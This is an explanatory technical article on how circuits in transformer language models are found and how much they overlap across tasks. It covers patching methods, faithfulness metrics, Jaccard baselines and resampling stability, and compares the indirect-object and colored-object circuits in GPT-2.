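# Reuse of circuit components across tasks in transformer language models

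## Circuits and how their overlap is measured

Component reuse means that the same internal parts of a language model contribute to more than one task. The topic belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained neural network's output by tracing the computations inside it. Researchers usually pick one narrow task, such as ending a sentence with the right person's name, and look for the small set of parts, called a circuit, that accounts for most of the model's performance on it. From 2023 onward, several groups compared the circuits of two or more tasks and found many parts in common.

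Finding circuits takes a lot of labor, so it would help if models reused the same parts across tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task in its own separate way, a complete collection of circuits would leave researchers no better off than the raw model does. If the parts recur, what researchers learn about one task carries over to others. A count of shared parts is easy to misread, though, because it depends heavily on how the researchers found the parts.

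### From tokens to a prediction

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of the early circuit work studied GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that the model's 12 layers update in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, and each of these components computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. Because these outputs accumulate, a head in layer 2 can directly influence a component in layer 11.

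An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with high weights. An MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a number from the vector at that position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

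After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Researchers treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for most of the model's behavior on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a group of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that carry out most of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something.

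### Patching one pair of prompts

In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the natural next word is "Mary". If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the answer becomes "John". The original prompt is called clean and the changed one corrupted. Both have the same length, grammar and subject matter, so any component that responds only to those features behaves the same way on both.

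Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12, and that the corrupted run reverses them. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is then +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Activation patching uses this scale to find out which components carry the information about the changed name:

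1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the clean prompt, but at one chosen head overwrite the output with the stored one, and let all later components compute as usual.
3. Read off the logit difference. If it has fallen from 3 to 1, that head was worth two logits.
4. Put the head back and repeat with the next one, which takes 144 runs to cover the heads of GPT-2 Small.

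*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction noising, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising pastes clean outputs into the corrupted run instead, and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. Denoising one of two heads changes nothing if the job needs both, and noising one changes nothing if the other can do the job alone. GPT-2 Small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the main heads that copy the name into the prediction, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over.

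The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components patching can detect. A head that signals that a name comes next has the same output on both prompts above, so it scores zero even if the model needs it. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" would instead pick out components that respond to whether a name is repeated.

Path patching isolates one route between components, whereas ordinary patching disturbs everything downstream of the patched component. For example, a researcher may find that a head in layer 7 matters and suspect that it works by steering where a head in layer 9 attends. In path patching, only the layer-9 head receives the corrupted version of the layer-7 head's output, while every other component receives the clean version. The layer-9 head's altered output then flows on to the logits. If the logit difference falls by as much as it did under ordinary patching,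 the influence runs through the layer-9 head. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique and used it to work backward, first finding the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those.

Both methods need a separate run for each thing they test, and a model has far more edges than heads. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, a model with the same layout as GPT-2 Small, 12 layers of 12 heads. Attribution patching replaces the thousands of runs with a linear estimate:

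change in logit difference ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference responds to a tiny change in that activation. If the activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every edge.

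The estimates are less accurate than real patching because the true response is usually a curve. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with true effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. They found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, across three tasks, the top-ranked edges matched circuits found by hand better than those found by ACDC, an older algorithm that removes edges one at a time by real patching. A later variant, EAP-IG, follows the curve more closely by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and much of the recent work on overlap relies on it.

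Ablation tests a component without a second prompt. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and observes how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation also removes anything the component contributes equally to every prompt, which later components may depend on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for this reason, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name is present but remove which name it is.

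### How well a circuit does alone

Researchers score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and dividing the remaining logit difference by the full model's. This ratio is called faithfulness. On the IOI task, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, giving a faithfulness of 87%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% because some heads reduce the logit difference, and a circuit may leave them out.

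A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven published studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. When they rescored the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness. Its faithfulness fell when they replaced activations with ones from a different prompt instead of the averages used in the original study, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Median faithfulness was well above 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, the combination that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

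The result also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and a circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same gap in the real data, where scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average.

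Whether an evaluation keeps only the selected edges can matter more than any of these choices. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of every selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the selected edges lowered the measured accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

Some of these choices have no right answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm is known. One of its heads receives an input whose only useful content is positional information, which is the same for every prompt. That connection must be in the circuit under zero ablation, which deletes the information, but can be left out under patching from another prompt, which supplies the same information. For IOI, they similarly recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include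 the components that determine that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if it should include only those that select between names.

### Counting shared components

Given two circuits, A and B, the simplest measure of overlap is the shared fraction, the number of common components divided by the size of one circuit. The Jaccard index divides by the number of components found in either:

J = |A and B| / |A or B|

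If two circuits have 20 heads each and share 10, their shared fraction is 50% and their Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33. The two measures can differ more when the circuits are different sizes. If a 40-head circuit contains all the heads of a 10-head circuit, the shared fraction is 100% of the smaller circuit and 25% of the larger. Their Jaccard index is 0.25, the highest possible for circuits of these sizes.

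Papers do not always make clear which measure of overlap they use. Merullo and colleagues describe 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, as shared between the circuits for IOI and a task about colored objects. Four heads appear only in the IOI circuit and three only in the other. Since 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, the 78% appears to be a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either circuit. As a fraction of each circuit, the overlap would be 86% for IOI and 89% for colored objects. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact solution to the problem of quantifying overlap.

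Whether an overlap is high depends on how much overlap would occur by chance. If two sets of 20 heads are chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 Small, each head in one set has a 20/144 chance of being in the other. The sets therefore share 20 × 20 / 144, or about 2.8, heads on average, which gives a J of about 0.07. Fewer than one pair of sets in a hundred would share seven or more heads. Chance overlap also rises with circuit size. J is about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's components, and about 0.18 if each contains 30%.

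This baseline is too low because important components are not spread evenly. Heads that write the answer are mostly in the late layers. If two circuits of 20 heads were both drawn at random from the 48 heads in the last four layers of GPT-2 Small, the expected overlap would be 8.3 heads and J would be about 0.26, more than three times the naive figure, even if the tasks were unrelated.

MLP blocks make the problem worse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 234 components including 26 MLP blocks, circuits from one discovery method were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. If two circuits in that model each consisted of 23 MLP blocks chosen at random, a tenth of all components, their J would be about 0.79.

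A fairer control therefore shares some of the circuit's features. Li and Subramani draw random sets of components from outside the circuit, with as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit has. They measure accuracy after removing the control and after removing the circuit, subtract the second from the first, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control and 30% without the circuit, the result is (80 − 30) / 90, or 0.56. They do not match the control to the circuit by layer, so some of the difference could still come from depth.

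The circuit of an unrelated task is a stricter baseline for overlap, since it comes from the same search. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 Small for comparing years has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit. This is evidence against the idea that any two circuits look alike, but both circuits come from manual analyses of a small model, and the two analyses concentrated on different parts of it.

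### The same task, searched twice

A circuit also depends on the cut-off a researcher applies to the scores that patching gives each component. Li and Subramani use two cut-offs, keeping, for example, the top 10% of components for each prompt, and then only those that recur in some minimum share of 1,000 prompts. The components that recurred in at least 85% of the prompts covered 61% of an average prompt's circuit, and those that recurred in all of them covered 38.5%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, the size of the circuit changed by a factor of two to three. The discovery method matters as well. Two popular methods can produce circuits for the same task that differ more than the circuits one method produces for two different tasks.

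If circuits found for the same task overlap poorly with each other, comparing circuits across tasks can show little. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this self-overlap in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and year comparison. They built 100 datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the edges it selected. J averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. It was about 0.8 when they used paraphrased prompts or newly generated examples. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 Small. An edge overlap of 0.5 between two tasks should therefore usually be compared with a self-overlap of about 0.56 to 0.8, rather than with 1.

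An edge's measured effect varies from prompt to prompt partly because of the model itself, not only because of approximations in the measurement. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small, its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the effect linearly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

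Their most worrying results come from changing the search settings, which lowered J to as little as 0.086 and 0.071 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The first value compares a circuit of 10 edges with one of 28. They share three edges, and the difference in size alone meant that J could not exceed 0.36. The second compares circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. The circuits in that IOI test also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations of the model, and it is not surprising that they differed. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average J over at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

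Some recent circuits would come close. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the distinction between living and lifeless things, reports a J between 0.8 and 1.0 over three random seeds with different subsets of the data. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which looks for circuits behind toxic and sycophantic output in Gemma 2 2B, found 0.77 and 0.58 for edges, and 0.86 and 0.62 for nodes. These studies used three and two seeds respectively, far fewer than 100 resamples, but the *CircuitSteer* result fits the expectation that lists of components are more stable than lists of the connections between them.

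Two proposals try to remove this fragility. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) replaces the cut-off with a "soft" circuit, which scores every edge by how much removing it changes performance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) wraps any existing discovery method in a procedure that guarantees the circuit stays the same when up to a fixed number of examples are added, removed or replaced. Its language circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy, which suggests that many edges in ordinary circuits are there only because of the particular examples sampled.

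Two circuits can have a low Jaccard index and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some filler, and A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and ran ACDC three times per model in each of five frequency conditions, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but so did circuits from repeated runs under the same condition. Edges found in only one condition helped about as much on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same method can detect functional differences. The team trained six small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and there it found circuits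 that differed in both structure and function.

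## Three reasons two tasks can share a component

Even when an overlap survives resampling and exceeds what unrelated tasks share, its size doesn't explain why two tasks use the same component. There are three broad explanations, which differ in how far a researcher can apply findings about one task to the other.

The most useful reason would be a shared procedure, where the component computes the same function of its input in both tasks. For instance, a mover head copies the word it attends to into the prediction, so it can supply a name in one task and a color in another.

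The overlap may instead come from coincident heuristics, which are narrow rules that happen to share a component. Unrelated rules may sit in the same component, so that a head does one job on names and a different one on line breaks. Or one narrow rule may fire in both tasks because the prompts look alike. For example, a head might lower the score of any name that has already appeared twice. It would help with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". It would also help with "Anna drinks tea and Anna's brother Tom drinks coffee. The one who drinks coffee is", although that prompt is about who drinks what. Researchers have found many narrow rules of this general kind in how models do arithmetic.

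Two tasks can share a component because it is common infrastructure that nearly every task needs, in which case finding it in both circuits reveals little about either. One example is a first-layer head in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks, studied on the task of completing Python documentation. Patching this head changed the logit difference by up to 1.1 at some positions. But forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1, so nearly all it did was re-encode that token for later heads to read. Any circuit whose heads depend on the words themselves would probably include it. MLP blocks may often play this role in larger models. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks, MLP blocks made up the vast majority of the shared components, while attention heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task.

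### Four tests

The baseline test compares the overlap between the two tasks with the overlap between unrelated tasks. The role test compares what the component responds to and what kind of output it writes in each task. The transfer test pastes the component's activation on a prompt from one task into the model's run on a prompt from the other, then checks for the effect that the supposed procedure predicts. The changed-input test checks on new prompts whether the shared part predicts where the model succeeds and fails.

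| Explanation | Baseline test | Role test | Transfer test | Changed-input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared procedure | Overlap above that of unrelated tasks | Same role, same kind of output | Activation has the expected effect in the other task | Successes and failures follow the procedure in both tasks |
| Coincident heuristics: unrelated rules in one component | Overlap near that of unrelated tasks | Different roles | No effect, or an irrelevant one | Failures in one task say nothing about the other |
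| Coincident heuristics: one rule, similar prompts | Overlap above that of unrelated tasks | Same role | Works while both prompts have the surface feature | Failures follow the surface feature |
| Common infrastructure | Overlap near that of unrelated tasks | Same role, in every task | Little effect specific to either task | Damage to the component hurts unrelated tasks too |

A narrow rule triggered by similar prompts is the hardest to tell from a shared procedure, because it can pass the first three tests. The head that makes repeated names less likely computes the same thing in both of the prompts above. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change the prompt so that the rule and the task lead to different answers. If the last sentence about Anna and Tom becomes "The one who drinks tea is", the right answer is Anna, but the head makes that answer less likely. If the tasks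 shared a procedure for finding who drinks what, that procedure would still give the right answer.

The transfer test can give both false negatives and false positives. Pasting an activation from one prompt into another can fail because the activation refers to a word that the second prompt does not contain, even if the component works the same way in both. The test can also seem to succeed when the two prompts have the same answer, since anything that favors that answer will look like a transferred computation. Careful experimenters therefore use prompts with different answers and predict which word should become more likely.

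More than one explanation can apply to the same pair of circuits. Two circuits could share early MLP blocks because every task needs them, a mover head because both tasks copy a word, and a third component because both prompts repeat a name. More than one explanation can also apply to a single head if it has several functions and the two tasks share only one of them. A researcher therefore has to test each component separately, because a single explanation for the whole overlap may be wrong for most of it.

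### One head, two unrelated jobs

Suppose a head can write in two perpendicular directions of the residual stream, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). In task A, which ends a sentence with a name, it writes 2u. In task B, which closes a bracket, it writes 2v. Later layers turn each unit along u into 1.5 logits for the right name and each unit along v into 1.5 logits for the right bracket. Ablating the head lowers the right token's logit by 3 in either task, so patching puts the head in both circuits. If every head in the two circuits worked this way, the circuits' Jaccard index would be 1.

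The head's outputs for the two tasks are orthogonal, since (2, 0) · (0, 2) = 0. If a researcher patches its task A output into a task B prompt, its contribution to the bracket falls from three logits to zero, as it would under ablation, and the name gains three logits in a sentence that calls for a bracket. Counting shared heads gives full overlap, although the two tasks have no computation in common.

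Perpendicular outputs don't prove this, however. A mover head that copies "Mary" in one prompt and "red" in another is doing the same thing both times, yet its two outputs may be nearly perpendicular. The toy head has two separate jobs only if it also attends to different things, a name in one task and an open bracket in the other. The role test therefore has to compare the rule that connects input to output in each task, not just the output vectors.

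Head 4 of layer 1 in the four-layer transformer has several jobs. When the model fills in argument names in Python documentation, the head attends to the last few tokens at some positions. At another position in the same prompt, it acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. In other code, it attends from one indented line to a line with deeper indentation. Researchers built prompts for each behavior and, at the position where it occurs, forced the head to attend only to the marker that opens the text. The accuracy of the model's top prediction fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for recent tokens. Each test used between 50 and 120 prompts from one template, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary code, but the head clearly matters for all three behaviors.

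Large models have such heads too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting heads, examines one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to tracking the width of a line of text. Over a broad sample of text, the head also attended between the two tokens of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the pieces of long words, from "ability" to "interpret". Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Both the attention patterns and an analysis of individual examples had missed this limit.

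Components with several unrelated roles, called polysemantic, may be the norm. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every attention head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them, or about 130 of 144, are polysemantic. The estimate rests on qualitative judgment, and someone who saw a common template where the researchers saw separate roles would reach a lower figure. But if it is roughly right, two unrelated tasks will often use the same head for different reasons.

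Neurons can also have several meanings, but a neuron always writes along one fixed vector. If it fires for two unrelated reasons, later components can distinguish them only by using the activity of other neurons. Researchers call this superposition, where a layer represents more features (directions that stand for particular properties of the text) than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. A head can write in many directions, so, as Luger and colleagues point out, it can keep unrelated jobs apart in its own output without superposition. They did not determine which kind of polysemanticity the line-width head has.

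Luger and colleagues' best guess is that another head they studied does one general job across different tasks. Earlier work had identified it as the head that picks the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it also helps to classify the sentiment of a text and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. In every example they examined, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The features that mark a correct answer and those that mark other kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. When they ran the same analysis on the year behavior of the line-width head, they found only features about years. However, they looked at only a handful of examples of the answer-selecting head and say they lack a description of its role precise enough to test.

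### Independent computations in shared heads

Nobody knows a language model's true computation in advance, so it is hard to tell an attention head with several jobs from one with a single job that researchers have failed to recognize. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by several hidden processes. To predict the next token, the model must update a separate estimate for each process, and the mathematics of the processes determines what those updates should be.

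The setting builds on *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which found that transformers store such estimates in perpendicular subspaces, one for each process. For five independent processes with three hidden states each, tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 3 = 15 probabilities, while tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ = 243. Since the estimates occupy separate subspaces, one might expect separate heads to update them.

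The ICML paper found that independent processes need not use separate heads, because the required update determines only the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose process A needs a total of 2 along u and process B needs 2 along v. One head could write (2, 0) and another (0, 2), or both could write (1, 1). Later layers receive only the total, which is (2, 2) either way. The model performs the same two independent updates, but the circuits for the two processes share no heads in the first arrangement and all of them in the second. In the trained transformers, some heads specialized in one process, some combined to handle one process, and some contributed to several. Which arrangement emerged depended on the mathematical properties of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. When single heads looked uninterpretable, the researchers recovered the predicted computation with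 a measure they call effective subspace attention, which combines where the heads attend with what they write into each subspace.

This shows that two tasks can use exactly the same heads without sharing any computation, but not how often that happens in language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviors in language models are also spread across several heads, but they know of no confirmed example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives some evidence that they are. It splits the weights of a model's attention layers into learned parts and finds that most of the parts that compute queries and keys have nonzero weights in every head of a layer. The paper calls this evidence weak because a weight can be nonzero without doing anything important.

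### The same job in different heads

Overlap can also be low when two tasks use the same algorithm. Suppose that heads X and Y each copy names on both tasks, and that either head is enough. A search that removes one head at a time may drop X on one task and Y on the other. The two circuits then have a Jaccard index of zero.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the copying circuits that differed between rare and common tokens. When several routes can do the same job, small differences between inputs can change which one the search finds. They also swapped internal activations between the frequency conditions and found them interchangeable, so the circuits passed a transfer test despite their different structure. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, where a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and its verb, showed the same pattern in all five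 Pythia models.

The heads that perform a task can also change while the behavior stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number early on, but a head in layer 13 later became more important. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behavior had stabilized.

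### When two circuits count as the same

Within one model, we can tell whether two tasks use the same attention head by checking its layer and number. This doesn't work across models, because the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* proposes five ways in which circuits in different models could correspond. They could have the same effect on behavior, arise at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, have similar internal connections, or occupy similar positions in the space of weights. Trott tried this out on heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random initializations each. The heads appeared at very similar times in models of the same size, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Trott compared only where the heads attend, so the results do not show that they have the same function.

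Agreement on function would not be enough either, because several algorithms can compute the same function. Earlier work summarized by Bayat Makou and colleagues exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations of tiny networks that compute Boolean functions. It found several error-free circuits for the same network, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network equally well.

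Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare two models' algorithms without writing them down. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether one variant's internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. The score is 1 if both outcomes are equally likely, and 0 if the variant of the same model is always closer.

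Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers with six known algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. However, two Pythia models scored higher with GPT-2 models than they could explain. The method also needs a circuit as input, so a mistake about which components lie outside the circuit affects the score.

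Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2: identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that both depend mainly on grammar. However, the score was already 0.48 across tokens of all kinds.

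## Indirect objects and colored objects in GPT-2

The best-known evidence for a shared procedure comes from two circuits in GPT-2 models, the IOI circuit and one that answers a question about the color of an object in a list. Merullo and colleagues reproduced the IOI circuit in a larger model than GPT-2 Small, then looked for the same heads in the color task.

### The indirect-object circuit, head by head

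The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". On sentences like this, GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gives it an average probability of 49%. Because John appears twice and Mary once, one can find the answer by listing the names, removing the repeated one and copying the name that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 attention heads in their circuit, which they sort into seven types, do roughly this. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

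Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) act at the second "John", attending back to the first "John" and writing a signal about its position into the residual stream.

Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) act at "went", the word after the first "John". They attend one position back, so the residual stream at "went" also carries the information that the previous word was "John".

Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) depend on that information. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the word after the first "John". In ordinary text, an induction head would then make "went" more likely as the next word. Here its output is instead another signal that "John" is a repeat and of where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, but they tested what the signal contains. When they patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences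 with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads, which come next. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final "to", where the model must produce the name. On average, they put about half of their attention on the second "John", and they carry the signals stored there to the final position. Later heads compute their queries from the residual stream at that position, so the inhibition heads can change where the later heads attend.

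The inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information: which name is the repeated one, and where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
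| Reversed (Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position. N is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. This matters for reuse because a signal to avoid a position does not depend on the word there being a name, so it could work just as well on a list of colors.

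Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at "to", and they copy whichever name they attend to. Because the inhibition heads reduce their attention to both mentions of "John", they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name on average. Wang and colleagues computed what each mover head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

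Negative mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to the same places but lower the score of the name they attend to, here the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the model from being overconfident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The remaining eight are backup mover heads, which contribute little until a researcher removes the main ones. Four of them behave much like the main mover heads, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

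The circuit contains only attention heads, although the task also needs MLP blocks. The model could still do the task when any one MLP block other than the first was removed, but when Wang and colleagues removed all the blocks after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which favors the wrong name. The list of heads is probably incomplete too. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

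### The same search on a question about colors

GPT-2 Small does poorly on the Colored Objects task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the IOI analysis on this model. It preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their examples, and they found the same types of head as in GPT-2 Small. The main difference was the negative mover head, 19.1. Negative mover heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the right name, but head 19.1 attends to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its logit. This head had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other.

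The Colored Objects prompt is a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. It opens with a solved example in which a table holds an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the answer to a question about the textbook is "Orange". The test follows in the same format, with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table. The model has to answer "What color is the pencil?" by continuing the text after "A:". The objects come from a list of 17 and the colors from a list of eight. The three objects in a test are all different, as are their colors.

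GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three colors in the test, but it output the right one only 49.6% of the time. Guessing among the three would be right 33% of the time, so the circuit explains a skill that is weak in this model.

For each of 1,000 prompts, Merullo and colleagues made a variant that differed only in which of the three objects the question was about. They then used path patching to work backward from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had. The two circuits compare as follows, with the earlier paper's sentence about Matthew and Robert as the IOI example:

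| Step | Indirect objects ("Robert gave a ring to") | Colored objects ("What color is the pencil?") |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second "Robert" to the first | Largely the same heads link the second "pencil" to the first |
| Steer the copying | Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) turn the mover heads away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7, 12.15) turn the mover heads toward "blue" |
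| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | Largely the same mover heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1, with a large effect | Head 19.1 accounts for only about 1% of the logit difference |

The two circuits overlap most clearly in their mover heads. On Colored Objects, head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and head 16.15 for 13%, and both are also important movers on IOI. They meet the role test because, in each task, the more one of these heads attends to a candidate word, the more it raises that word's score.

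### How large the overlap is

When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their search, the IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head appear only in the IOI circuit, which has 29 heads in total. Three content gatherer heads appear only in the Colored Objects circuit, which has 28.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which used published circuits to test whether AI agents can reproduce human analyses, lists 27 heads for Colored Objects: 11 movers, seven content gatherers and nine duplicate-token or induction heads. The list roughly confirms the circuit's size but not its membership. If only three heads are unique to the Colored Objects circuit, at least four of the seven content gatherers must also belong to the IOI circuit, where Merullo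 and colleagues describe no such role. The list also omits head 18.5, which Merullo and colleagues name as a mover in both tasks. The two accounts may use different cut-offs, but a change of a few heads in either circuit would change the 78% overlap.

Chance cannot explain an overlap of this size. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from 384, would share 29 × 28 / 384, or about 2.1 heads on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.04. Matching for depth raises the expected overlap only to about three heads, if both circuits have the same number of heads of each type as the list of 27, drawn at random from the layers where those types occur.

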